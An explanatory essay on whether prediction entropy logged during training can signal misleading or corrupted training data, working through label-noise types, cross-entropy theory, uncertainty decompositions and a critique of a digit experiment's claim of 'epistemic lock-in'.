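# Prediction entropy during training as a signal of whether a model's data is trustworthy

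## The proposal and the background it needs

Prediction entropy measures how uncertain a machine-learning model's output is. A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible answer, and the entropy is low when one answer has nearly all of the probability and high when many answers share it. Developers can log the entropy at every step of training with almost no extra computation. In 2026 a group led from the China Mobile Research Institute proposed that the trend and fluctuations of the logged entropy might show that recent training data was misleading, even while the model's accuracy looks normal.

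In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to recognise digits. For the first 30% of training, every 3 was labelled 8 and every 5 was labelled 6. All labels were correct after that. The network ended with high accuracy, so a developer who checked only the final score would have no reason to suspect a problem. The researchers tested whether the network's record of its own uncertainty still showed the early mislabelling. They call the suspected damage epistemic lock-in, a lasting effect of misleading early data on a model's uncertainty after its accuracy has recovered.

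### Training, loss and entropy

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given an image of a digit, its last layer produces ten raw scores, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_i is the score for digit i. Each probability is positive, and the ten add up to 1.

In each training step, the network processes a small batch of images, and a loss function compares the network's probabilities with the labels. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the image's label. The loss is about 0.11 when p = 0.9 and about 2.30 when p = 0.1. Backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and the optimizer moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training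 run repeats this step thousands of times.

The training procedure works the same way whether or not a label is true. For the cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to each raw score is p_i − y_i, where p_i is the probability the network gives to digit i, and y_i is 1 for the label given and 0 for every other digit. If a picture of a 3 is labelled 8, the training step raises the score for 8 and lowers the score for 3, using the same formula as if the picture showed an 8. Developers therefore keep a test set of images that they don't use in training and whose labels they trust. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's most probable answer is correct.

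Prediction entropy uses the probabilities p_i of all the possible answers. It is H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, measured in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. If the network gives one image of a 3 a probability of 0.9 for "3" and 0.1 for "8", the entropy is 0.33 nats. If it gives a second image of a 3 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. Both answers count as correct, so accuracy doesn't distinguish the two images, but the second has about twice the entropy of the first. For ten digits, entropy ranges from zero, when one answer has probability 1, to ln 10, about 2.30, when each has probability 0.1.

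If the probabilities on the first image are swapped, so that "8" gets 0.9 and "3" gets 0.1, the answer is wrong and the cross-entropy loss against the true label rises from 0.11 to 2.30. The entropy is still 0.33, because its formula doesn't use the label. Entropy is therefore a label-free signal, meaning a statistic computed from the model's outputs alone, while the loss is a label-based signal. This is much of entropy's appeal when the labels are suspect, though a false label can still affect it indirectly if training on that label changes the model's weights.

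In the digit experiment, Zhang and colleagues averaged H over each batch and logged the average at every step. The sequence of logged values is the entropy trajectory. Its trend and its variance in a sliding window (for example, the most recent 50 values) both matter for the proposal. The variance is large when the entropy fluctuates widely and small when it is steady or changes slowly.

Researchers often score such a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen positive case, such as a training step with false labels, than for a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means the signal separates the two groups perfectly.

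### Reinforcement learning

The proposal also covers reinforcement learning, where a learner (the agent) has no labels to copy and improves by trial and error. In each state, the agent takes an action, then receives a numerical reward and a new state. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time. A discount factor gives later rewards less weight. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026), a companion paper from the same group, uses this setup and builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), as does the group's *Learning to Trust Experience*. PPO lets the current policy act for a while, then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent's forecast of the return.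 Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. PPO also limits how much any one update can gain by moving the policy away from the previous version. Policy entropy is the entropy of the action probabilities. Corruption in this setting usually affects the reward, and the counterpart of test accuracy is the return the agent earns when the rewards are true.

### Kinds of untrustworthy data

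Data is trustworthy when its labels, rewards or observations reflect the task the developer wants the model to learn. Data can fail this standard in several ways, and an internal signal such as prediction entropy may well detect some but not others.

**Random corruption** is false data without a learnable rule. The standard laboratory version is symmetric label noise. As *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes it, an example keeps its correct label with probability 1 − ξ, where ξ is the noise rate, and otherwise gets one of the other classes with equal probability. With ten digits and a noise rate of 0.3, 70% of the 3s still carry the label 3, and each wrong digit appears on about 3% of them. The correct label is still by far the most common. A network can memorise the individual errors, but they contain no pattern that carries over to new images. The equivalent in reinforcement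 learning is to replace some of the rewards with random numbers.

**Consistent corruption** follows a fixed rule that a model can learn, such as labeling every 3 as an 8. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on mathematical word problems in *Stable but Wrong*, a later paper by the same lead author. For problems that mention percentages, ratios or fractions, they multiplied the correct final answer by 1.25. Someone who knew no arithmetic could not tell from the regularity of these answers that they were false. For rewards, the simplest case is a flipped sign, which makes the agent lose points for whatever the task should reward.

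Other kinds of label noise fall between these two. Under pair noise, the wrong label always comes from one confusable class, but only some of the examples get it. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* describes this as harder than symmetric noise because the wrong labels are visually plausible. If 40% of the 3s are labeled 8, the errors all go to one class, but 3 is still the majority label. If 60% are labeled 8, the majority label is wrong, and a network that fits the data well will classify 3s as 8s. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) adds that in practice the chance of a wrong label often depends on the individual input, because ambiguous or degraded examples are mislabeled more often. Real errors of this kind occur on examples that a model would be uncertain about anyway.

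A third possibility is **correct labels tied to an irrelevant cue**. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues selected chest X-rays from a public collection called PadChest so that every image of an enlarged heart was a front-to-back view and every normal image was a back-to-front view, without altering any image or diagnosis. The trained network reached 97.9% accuracy on validation images with the same pairing. Accuracy fell to about 40% on images with the pairing reversed, which suggests that the network had learned to recognise the view rather than the disease. PadChest as a whole does not have this perfect pairing, but a hospital that uses one machine for its sickest patients could produce a similar pattern by accident.

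The last kind is **corruption that depends on the learner's own behaviour**. Another experiment in *Stable but Wrong* changed the labels of car images, with probability 0.5, according to the network's current prediction. When the prediction was right, the label became the wrong class that the network considered most probable. When the prediction was wrong, the label became that prediction, which confirmed the network's mistake. Reinforcement learning has this kind of loop by default, because the agent's actions determine which states and rewards it meets next. If false rewards steer the agent away from some states, it may never collect the experience that would correct the error.

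### The argument and its four premises

In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang and colleagues describe the learner's problem with a hidden variable. Each experience is either reliable or systematically misleading, and the learner never observes which. A single misleading experience may look exactly like a rare but truthful one, and the learner's current state influences what data it gets next. Under these conditions, they argue, a method that relies only on momentary signals of performance (reward, loss, gradient size) may settle on a wrong answer with no visible sign of trouble. Their intuition is that such signals cannot distinguish naturally noisy feedback, which varies widely but is right on average, from feedback that is steady but false.

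The proposed remedy is to look at how learning unfolds over many steps. This evidence is called endogenous because it comes from the learner's own training behaviour and needs no outside labels of reliability. In the reinforcement-learning version, a program condenses the evidence into a weight between 0 and 1, called experience trust, that scales how strongly each experience changes the policy. In the digit experiment, the entropy is only logged and does not affect training.

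*Learning to Trust Experience* does not set the argument out as a numbered chain, but for entropy to do the work, all of the following have to hold:

1. Bad data disturbs the course of learning.
2. The disturbance shows in the entropy.
3. An observer can tell it from other causes of a change in entropy.
4. What the learner has already learned does not spoil its measure of itself.

If one of these fails for some kind of bad data, the entropy record cannot identify that kind of data, however well it does on the others.

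Zhang and colleagues' premise about disturbance requires bad data to affect the process of learning as well as its result, in a way that is visible without knowing the truth. They openly assume that "internal learning dynamics contain slowly varying information about experience credibility". This is a stronger claim than that false feedback changes what a model learns, which is hardly disputed. Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap*, argue that a learner will favour feedback over truth whenever it absorbs the feedback faster than it can evaluate the structure of the task. They report such a gap in 2,700 training runs with noisy labels across 30 datasets, and ordinary dense networks accumulated it as memorised errors. But they measured the gap in the networks against held-out true labels, so this result doesn't show that it can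 be detected without them.

Even if there is such a disturbance, it would not necessarily show up in entropy. In reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues track the variance of policy entropy, but also how much the policy drifts between updates and how consistent the preferred action is. Their companion paper uses the variance of value-prediction errors instead of entropy. These errors are the differences between the return an agent forecasts and the actual reward plus the return it forecasts one step later. Because they include the reward, their variance is a label-based signal. The premise about entropy also doesn't specify what pattern counts as a warning. In the digit experiment, the evidence is the trend in entropy after the labels become correct, while in reinforcement learning it is fluctuation within a window.

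Entropy changes during every training run, whether or not the data is corrupted. It usually falls as a classifier becomes more confident, and it can rise when the examples get harder. Zhang and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty in a requirement they call "Non-Confusion", which is that a system must distinguish noisy but unbiased feedback from systematically biased feedback. They test this in reinforcement learning with rewards that carry zero-mean random noise, which a good monitor should continue to trust. To rule out the separate effect of ordinary training, an experimenter needs a control run that repeats the same training without the corrupted data. Any difference between the two entropy trajectories can then be attributed only to the corruption.

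The remaining option is a signal from the learner itself. Zhang and colleagues want evidence "orthogonal to the immediate feedback", meaning evidence that does not repeat what the feedback already contains. Entropy meets this requirement only in the narrow sense that its formula contains no label, since the probabilities in the formula come from weights that the suspect data helped set. They do not claim that internal signals are enough against an adversary who adapts to the learner, and they allow that the training dynamics may then carry no usable information about credibility. The same worry arises without an adversary when the false labels follow a rule the network has learned or copy the network's own mistakes, because the labels and predictions then agree.

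## What entropy, its trend and its variance measure

The proposal works only if bad data can be detected from the entropy. A network trained with cross-entropy on enough data tends towards an entropy that depends on how predictable the labels are for each input, not on whether they are true.

### The optimum of cross-entropy

Suppose that images of a certain kind receive the label k with frequency p_k. The labels may vary because the images are hard to read, or because someone corrupted some of them. Let q_k be the probability that the network gives to label k. The average cross-entropy loss on these images is then

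−Σ p_k ln q_k = H(p) + Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k).

H(p) is the entropy of the labels, which training can't change. The remaining sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the network's probabilities match the label frequencies, and at that point the network's entropy H(q) equals H(p). *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) calls losses that are lowest at the true frequencies "proper".

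The gradient leads to the same conclusion. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that the derivative of the loss with respect to the raw score for label k, averaged over random draws of the label, is q_k − p_k. The average gradient is therefore zero only when q = p.

### Ten digits and four sets of labels

The table applies this result to images of digits. In the last row, the images are smudged so badly that the same shape could be any of four digits, but every label is the digit the writer intended.

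| Labels | Label frequencies | Entropy at the optimum (nats) | Are the labels true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 labelled 3 | 1 for "3" | 0 | Yes |
| Every 3 labelled 8 | 1 for "8" | 0 | No |
| 30% of the 3s relabelled at random with one of the nine other digits | 0.7 for "3", about 0.033 for each other digit | 1.27 | 70% are |
| Smudged images, correctly labelled | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for four digits | 1.28 | Yes |

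The 1.27 comes from h(0.3) + 0.3 ln 9, where h(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r) is the entropy of an event with probability r. The first term, about 0.61, is the uncertainty about whether the label is wrong. The second term, about 0.66, is the uncertainty about which of the nine wrong digits it is. A monitor that treated high entropy as a warning would flag the smudged images with true labels and pass the 3s that are all labelled 8.

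Random relabelling suits the proposal best. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, a 2021 paper on estimating label noise, notes that symmetric noise does not change the decision boundary. At the optimum, accuracy therefore looks normal, while the entropy on a clear 3 rises from 0 to 1.27.

If only some of the 3s are labelled 8, the entropy on images of a 3 is h(r), where r is the share of 3s labelled 8. It rises from 0 to a peak of 0.69 when r is 50%, then falls back to 0 when every 3 is labelled 8. The entropy is 0.67 at both 40% and 60%, although the network's answer for a 3 is right at 40% and wrong at 60%.

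False labels can even lower the entropy. *Label Noise* (2024) calculates how often a given label appears after corruption by multiplying the frequency of each true class by the probability that the corruption turns it into that label, then summing over the classes. With correct labels, an image that is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8 has an entropy of 0.69. If the corruption relabels every 3 as an 8, the entropy is 0, because the network no longer has to tell the two apart.

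Natural ambiguity is often milder than in the smudged example. CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 small photographs, each with the distribution of labels that people gave it. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) reports an average loss of 0.147 for a predictor that outputs exactly those distributions. By the formula above, this is also the average entropy of the human labels. On data like this, heavy random corruption would stand out on average, though individual photographs can be far more ambiguous than the mean.

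Real networks only approximate the optimum. The calculation also assumes that the labels keep varying, but in an ordinary dataset each image has one fixed label, right or wrong. A large network can memorise these labels, even random ones, which pushes its entropy on the training images towards zero. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested a related effect on CIFAR-10H by drawing each image's training label from the distribution of labels that people gave it. The network's loss against the human distributions was 0.503 when they drew new labels on every pass through the data, and 0.669 when they kept the same labels for 50 passes at a time.

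Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also measured how well the network's entropy followed human disagreement across images. The rank correlation was only about 0.39, even when the network trained on the full human distributions. The theory gives the value that entropy tends towards, but the measured entropy on a particular image may be far from that value.

### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty in a prediction. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, as with the smudged digits, and more examples of the same kind don't remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for instance when a digit classifier receives a picture of a shirt. The usual way to separate them is to compare several models that could all plausibly have resulted from training, such as networks that started from different random weights. A group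 of networks like this is an ensemble. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, give the standard decomposition:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information.

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged probabilities. Expected entropy is the average of the models' separate entropies and represents aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is total uncertainty minus expected entropy. It represents epistemic uncertainty and is large when the models give confident but conflicting answers.

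Suppose one model gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total entropy is ln 2, or 0.693. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the expected entropy is also 0.325 and the mutual information is the difference, 0.368. If both models instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the total and expected entropy are both 0.693 and the mutual information is 0. Total entropy therefore doesn't distinguish disagreement between models from shared uncertainty about the image.

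A single network gives only one set of probabilities, so the average is that same set and the difference is always zero. As *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out, mutual information requires the model's parameters to be random, and the weights of one trained network are fixed. A single network's entropy can even rank inputs in the wrong order. In the example, each of the conflicting models has an entropy of 0.325 on the input where knowledge is lacking and 0.693 on the ambiguous one. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if an ensemble has equal total entropy on two inputs but more mutual information on one of them, at least one of its members has lower entropy on that input.

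They also showed the problem experimentally by training networks on a mixture of ordinary digit images and generated ones with several plausible labels. Entropy was high on the ambiguous digits, as expected from the theory. On pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data, it ranged from low to high.

In a further test, an algorithm chose which images to have labelled from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. Accuracy peaked at about 50% when it chose by a single network's entropy, but reached 70% with 240 labelled images when it chose by how unfamiliar an image's internal features were. Entropy does much better when the data contains little ambiguity. In the same paper, it separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.94.

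An ensemble doesn't solve the problem of consistent corruption. If every 3 is labelled 8, all the networks learn to predict 8 from the same wrong labels, so the total entropy, expected entropy and mutual information are all close to zero on a clear 3.

### Disputes about the decomposition

Splitting entropy in this way remains standard practice, according to *probly* (2026), but recent work disputes what the parts measure. The dispute goes back to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022), which questioned both measures and the idea that they should add up to the total. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists three faults of mutual information. It isn't highest under complete ignorance, it doesn't always rise when the models' predictions spread further apart, and it can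 change when all the predictions shift together without spreading. That paper uses variances of the class probabilities instead. But *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that the change under a shift follows directly from the choice of loss.

Another dispute concerns the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case where this definition contradicts the mutual-information measure. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, the label always equals a hidden bit, 0 or 1, that the training examples carry no information about. The mutual information between the hidden bit and a label in the second region stays at ln 2 however many examples are added from the first region, but a single example from the second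 would reduce it to zero.

Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble can shrink to zero while this mutual information stays positive. Agreement between trained networks is therefore weak evidence that the data were sufficient to determine the answer, although these constructions are idealised and don't show how often ordinary ensembles fail.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat mutual information as an estimate of how far entropy would fall with unlimited new data, and argue that this estimate can be very inaccurate. They also derive entropy as the average cross-entropy loss that would result if the labels followed the model's own probabilities. If a network answers "8" with probability close to 1 for every image of a 3, this expected loss is close to zero, even though its actual loss against the true labels is very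 large.

If two networks are each completely certain, their mutual information can only be 0, if they agree, or 0.693, if they disagree. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) found in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that an ensemble of N networks has similar gaps in its possible values as long as its expected entropy is below ln 2 / N, or about 0.14 for five networks. In that range, mutual information and expected entropy can't vary independently. In their experiments on digits and photographs, mutual information made up a smaller share of total uncertainty as networks grew, falling to about 20% in the largest ones. An ensemble could therefore show little epistemic uncertainty partly because its networks are large and confident.

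### Calibration and overconfidence

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right. Among predictions it makes with probability 0.4, for example, about 40% should be correct. Calibration therefore depends on which labels the developer checks against. A network that answers "8" with near certainty for every 3 is badly calibrated against the true labels, but a check on data from the same corrupted source would not reveal this, because the network's answers match the false labels.

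An overconfident network gives its answers higher probabilities than its accuracy justifies, so its entropy is too low. Overconfidence often develops late in training. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, it can still reduce the loss by increasing the differences between its raw scores. With two classes and scores that differ by 2, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 and the entropy is 0.37. Doubling the difference to 4 lowers the entropy to 0.09 without changing the answer.

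Błasiok and colleagues explain why some networks are better calibrated than others. Older image classifiers were trained on small datasets until they fitted every example, so further reductions in training loss no longer meant lower loss on new images. Many newer models see so much data that their training and test losses stay close, and they are often well calibrated. Calibration also depends on the type of label. On CIFAR-10H, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.07 for networks trained only on the majority label, and below 0.02 for networks trained on the full distribution of human labels. Majority labels are mostly correct, but they leave out the disagreement between annotators that would have kept prediction entropy higher.

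### Trend and variance

If H_t is the batch-average entropy at step t, a window of length W contains the values H_{t−W+1} to H_t. Numbering the positions in the window j = 1, …, W, with midpoint c = (W + 1)/2, three statistics describe it:

- The windowed mean is m_t = (1/W) Σ H_{t−W+j}.
- The slope is b_t = Σ (j − c)(H_{t−W+j} − m_t) / Σ (j − c)². This is the least-squares trend, in nats per step.
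- The variance is v_t = (1/W) Σ (H_{t−W+j} − m_t)².

The variance includes the trend. Over a window of W steps, it equals b_t²(W² − 1)/12, where b_t is the slope of the fitted line, plus the variance of the values around that line. With a window of 50, the length Zhang and colleagues use for their reinforcement-learning descriptors, a perfectly smooth fall of 0.01 nats per step gives a variance of 0.021. Entropy that alternates between 0.14 nats above and 0.14 nats below a constant mean has nearly the same variance. A monitor meant to detect fluctuation should therefore subtract the trend first, or it will react to rapid, healthy learning.

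Even after that correction, variance has much the same limitation as the entropy level. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh calculate that when labels are random, the average squared size of the gradient on the raw scores is 1 − Σ p_k² at the optimum. This is 0 whether every 3 is labelled 3 or every 3 is labelled 8. It is 0.5 with 30% random relabelling and 0.7 for the smudged but correctly labelled images. Unpredictable labels keep disturbing the weights, which can make the entropy fluctuate, whereas a consistent false rule adds no such disturbance once the network has learned it. When the labels switch from true to false, however, q no longer matches p and the weights have to change, so entropy may move sharply before settling again.

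### Other causes of a change in entropy

Ordinary convergence has the largest effect on prediction entropy. An untrained network with ten classes typically starts with an entropy not far below the maximum of 2.30 nats, and the entropy falls as the network learns any predictable set of labels, true or false. The slope is steep early and flattens later, and the variance usually shrinks as the slope flattens. The early and late parts of a run will therefore differ even when the data is clean.

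In reinforcement learning, the timing of a fall in entropy can help in interpreting it. *Predictable GRPO* (2026), which models how language models train with one reinforcement-learning method, treats a fall after the reward has levelled off as comparatively harmless. A sharp fall while the reward is still changing marks the point where the paper's equations may stop describing the run. However, a monitor that uses this timing also needs the reward, so its signal is no longer label-free, and the reward may itself be corrupt.

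The learning-rate schedule also affects how entropy changes during training. The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step, and developers often reduce it as training goes on. Smaller steps generally make entropy fluctuate less, even when the data doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate linearly in their experience-trust runs, so a late drop in entropy variance could come partly from the schedule.

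The average entropy of a batch depends on which images are in it, even if the model's weights don't change. Suppose a tenth of all images have an entropy of 1.28 and the rest have none. The average over a random batch of 128 is then expected to be 0.128, with a standard deviation of about 0.034 from random sampling alone. If the share of ambiguous images doubles, so does the expected average, even if every label is correct. Averaging can also hide corruption. If 40% of the 3s are labelled 8, the entropy on 3s rises to 0.67, but the batch average rises by 0.067 because only about a tenth of the digits are 3s. A developer can avoid the effect of the mix by measuring entropy on the same fixed set of images at every step and recording it separately for each class.

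Some training methods raise entropy by design. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number and divides the remainder among the other classes. With targets of 0.91 for the correct digit and 0.01 for each of the other nine, the entropy at the optimum is 0.50 even though every label is right.

Reinforcement learning often uses an entropy bonus, which adds c × H(π), where H(π) is the policy's entropy, to the quantity the agent maximises so that it keeps trying different actions. In a single state with fixed rewards r(a), the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/c). If two actions earn rewards of 1 and 0 and c is 0.5, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 and the entropy is 0.37. Raising c to 1 increases the entropy to 0.58 with the same rewards. If c stays at 0.5 and corruption flips the sign of the rewards, the agent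 chooses the wrong action with probability 0.88, and the entropy is still 0.37.

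## A supervised test: wrong labels first, correct labels later

Zhang and colleagues base the supervised half of their argument on one experiment with digits. The network has a single hidden layer of 256 units and an output layer that gives ten probabilities. They trained it for 20,000 steps on batches of 128 images, with a learning rate of 0.001 and the Adam optimizer, which scales the step size separately for each weight. For the first 6,000 steps, they labeled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6, so the labels 3 and 5 never appeared. They used correct labels for the remaining 14,000 steps.

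The paper doesn't name its image dataset. If it was MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the network went through the images about 13 times with wrong labels and then about 30 times with correct ones.

The network ended with about 98% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Its batch-average entropy, which played no part in training, fell quickly while the labels were false and stayed low after the correct labels arrived. Zhang and colleagues measured how well high entropy, used as a warning sign, identified the first 6,000 training steps. The AUROC was 0.81, meaning that a random step from those 6,000 had higher entropy than a random later step 81% of the time.

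### The claim of lock-in

From these results, they conclude that "performance recovery does not imply epistemic recovery". The strongest argument for epistemic lock-in is that the network seems to have changed its answers without ever becoming less certain. It became confident while about a fifth of its labels were false, and when the labels changed, everything it had learned about 3s and 5s became wrong. One would expect it to become less certain for a while and then regain its confidence from correct examples, but its entropy never rose. Its internal state may therefore remain "irreversibly shaped by early misleading experience", even though its accuracy matches that of a network with no such history.

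If the claim is right, the entropy record would be one of the few places where a developer could see that a model's training was once compromised. Zhang and colleagues also predict that a person misled early on may later behave correctly while their confidence remains abnormal, which psychologists could check with confidence reports. In their reinforcement-learning runs, experience trust recovered after a period of inverted rewards, so they don't claim that early damage is always permanent.

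### What an AUROC of 0.81 can show

The steps with false labels are also the earliest in the run, when entropy is high whatever the labels are. If entropy fell at every step, each of the first 6,000 values would exceed all of the later 14,000, and the AUROC would be 1. A count of the steps remaining would also have an AUROC of 1, even though it doesn't depend on the labels.

Real entropy curves flatten out and fluctuate from batch to batch, which lowers the AUROC. If entropy falls for a fraction f of the first 6,000 steps and its values are then indistinguishable from those of the later phase, the AUROC is f + (1 − f)/2. This equals 0.81 when f is 0.62, or about 3,700 steps. A run with only correct labels would therefore also produce the published 0.81 if its entropy took about 3,700 steps to settle, which is roughly eight passes through MNIST.

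Zhang and colleagues compare the final accuracy with that of "a cleanly trained model", but they give no accuracy or entropy curve for such a model, and neither the paper's text nor its figure captions describe a clean control run. They also don't say how many times they repeated the digit experiment from different random starting weights, so the 0.81 may come from one run.

The false labels may even have made the early phase harder to detect from entropy. For the first 6,000 steps the network had only eight labels to learn, so its entropy probably fell somewhat faster than it would have with correct labels. A run with correct labels throughout might have had higher early entropy and an AUROC above 0.81.

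The AUROC also doesn't match the claim about lock-in, because it uses high entropy as the warning sign, whereas the evidence for lock-in is that entropy stayed low. If low entropy were the warning sign, the same data would give an AUROC of 0.19, far worse than chance. Any lock-in would be present after step 6,000, in the steps that the calculation counts as clean. The 0.81 therefore measures how well entropy separates the two phases of training, and no number in the experiment measures lock-in.

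A healthy classifier at this level of accuracy also has low entropy. If a well-calibrated network gives its answer a probability of 0.98 on every image and one alternative the other 0.02, its entropy is 0.10 nats. If it is instead certain about 96% of the images and evenly split between two digits on the other 4%, it is still right 98% of the time, but its average entropy is only 0.03 nats. The logged values also come from training batches, where a network that has gone through the images dozens of times usually makes even fewer errors than on the test set.

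### What should happen when the labels change

The argument for lock-in depends on the absence of a rebound in entropy, so we need to know how large a rebound to expect. Just before the switch to correct labels, the network gives "8" a probability close to 1 for a picture of a 3. Later it gives "3" a probability close to 1. If only these two digits share the probability during the change, the entropy peaks at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when they are equally likely. The 3s and 5s make up about a fifth of a batch, so even if all of them reached this peak at once, the batch average would rise by only 0.2 × 0.69, or about 0.14 nats. The true 8s and 6s might also become uncertain for a while, because the network now has to separate them from the 3s and 5s that had shared their labels. That would at most double the rise to 0.28 nats.

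The crossing should also be short. When the gradient keeps pointing the same way, Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. Suppose a typical image of a 3 activates 100 hidden units, each with an output of about 1. Changes in the output layer alone then raise the score for "3" by about 0.1 per step and lower the score for "8" by the same amount. If the two scores were 15 apart, the gap would close in about 75 steps, and the entropy would be above half its peak for only about 20 steps. These figures are rough, and in practice the images would cross at different times, making the rise in entropy longer and flatter. But a rise of this size and length could easily disappear in the ordinary fluctuation of a plot covering 20,000 steps, and smoothing would shrink it further.

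With scores 15 apart, the cross-entropy loss on each newly corrected image starts at about 15. The average loss over the batch jumps from near zero to about 3, which is about twenty times the largest expected rise in entropy on the 3s and 5s. A developer who logged the loss would notice the change at once, but the same jump would occur if the labels switched from true to false.

If the network corrected itself quickly and completely, we would therefore expect an entropy curve without a visible rebound. The accuracy also suggests that it corrected itself, because a network that still answered "8" for every 3 and "6" for every 5 could not get much above 80%. But some damage could remain. If the 2% of digits it still gets wrong were all 3s and 5s, it would be wrong on a tenth of those digits. Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy or entropy for each digit, so we can't tell whether this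 happened.

### Early blur and early mislabelling

Other experiments show that early data can permanently damage a network. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) blurred the CIFAR-10 photographs at the start of training, then trained for 160 more epochs (passes through the training data) on sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final test error was much higher than in a run without blur, and about three times as high in the worst case. They call the vulnerable stage a critical learning period, by analogy with children whose sight stays impaired if surgeons remove a cataract too late. In other runs, the blur lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm around epoch 30 and little or none late in training.

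In the experiment most relevant to the digits, Achille and his co-authors also permuted the labels early in training, so that the network learned the wrong names for the classes. It quickly regained its normal accuracy after they restored the correct labels. Turning the images upside down had no lasting effect either. Blur, by contrast, removes fine detail, so the network's early and middle layers fail to develop the features that depend on it. With permuted labels, the network can still learn good features, and most of the correction can take place in the last layer.

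The digit experiment differs slightly because Zhang and colleagues merged two pairs of classes, whereas a permutation keeps all ten separate. Their network may not have learned features that distinguish a 3 from an 8 by step 6,000. Still, the permutation result is evidence against assuming that consistent relabelling permanently affects a network.

The type of network doesn't rule out a lasting effect. Achille and colleagues found critical periods for blur in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, and in runs that used Adam. But the MNIST network had five hidden layers, and in their convolutional networks the damage grew with depth. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about depth in models simple enough to analyse mathematically. Zhang and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer, so one would expect any such effect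 to be weak.

Achille and colleagues also found that early blur had a lasting effect on an internal signal, the trace of the Fisher information matrix. This is the average of ‖∇ ln p(y|x)‖², where the gradient is over the weights and the label y is drawn from the network's own output probabilities. It measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the output, and it needs no true labels. In ordinary training it rises and then declines. After early blur it grew larger and stayed well above its level in an undamaged run, even once the images were sharp. The digit experiment has no such control run. However, the labels in Achille and colleagues' runs were correct throughout, and the damage also showed in test accuracy.

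In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) found lasting harm from false labels. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 epochs and altered the training data during the first 1,000. In two of the conditions, every label was wrong at the start, and the share of correct labels rose steadily until all were right. In every condition, they used the full, correct dataset for the last 1,500 epochs.

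| Training data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, drawn afresh every epoch | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, each kept until its correction | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Correct labels, but only a small, growing part of the dataset | 0.18% | 23.4% |

Training error hardly differs between the conditions, but test error clearly shows the damage, so a developer who looked only at training error would have missed it. The damage was greatest in the condition with no false labels, where the network started with too few examples. Lasting damage from early training therefore doesn't prove that the early data was untrustworthy.

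Igl and colleagues drew the wrong labels at random, which may explain why their result differs from the permutation result. A network can fit random labels only by memorising individual images, and features suited to that task may generalise badly. The researchers' own explanation, the legacy feature hypothesis, is that a network tends to reuse old features that are relevant to the new data, even if better ones are available.

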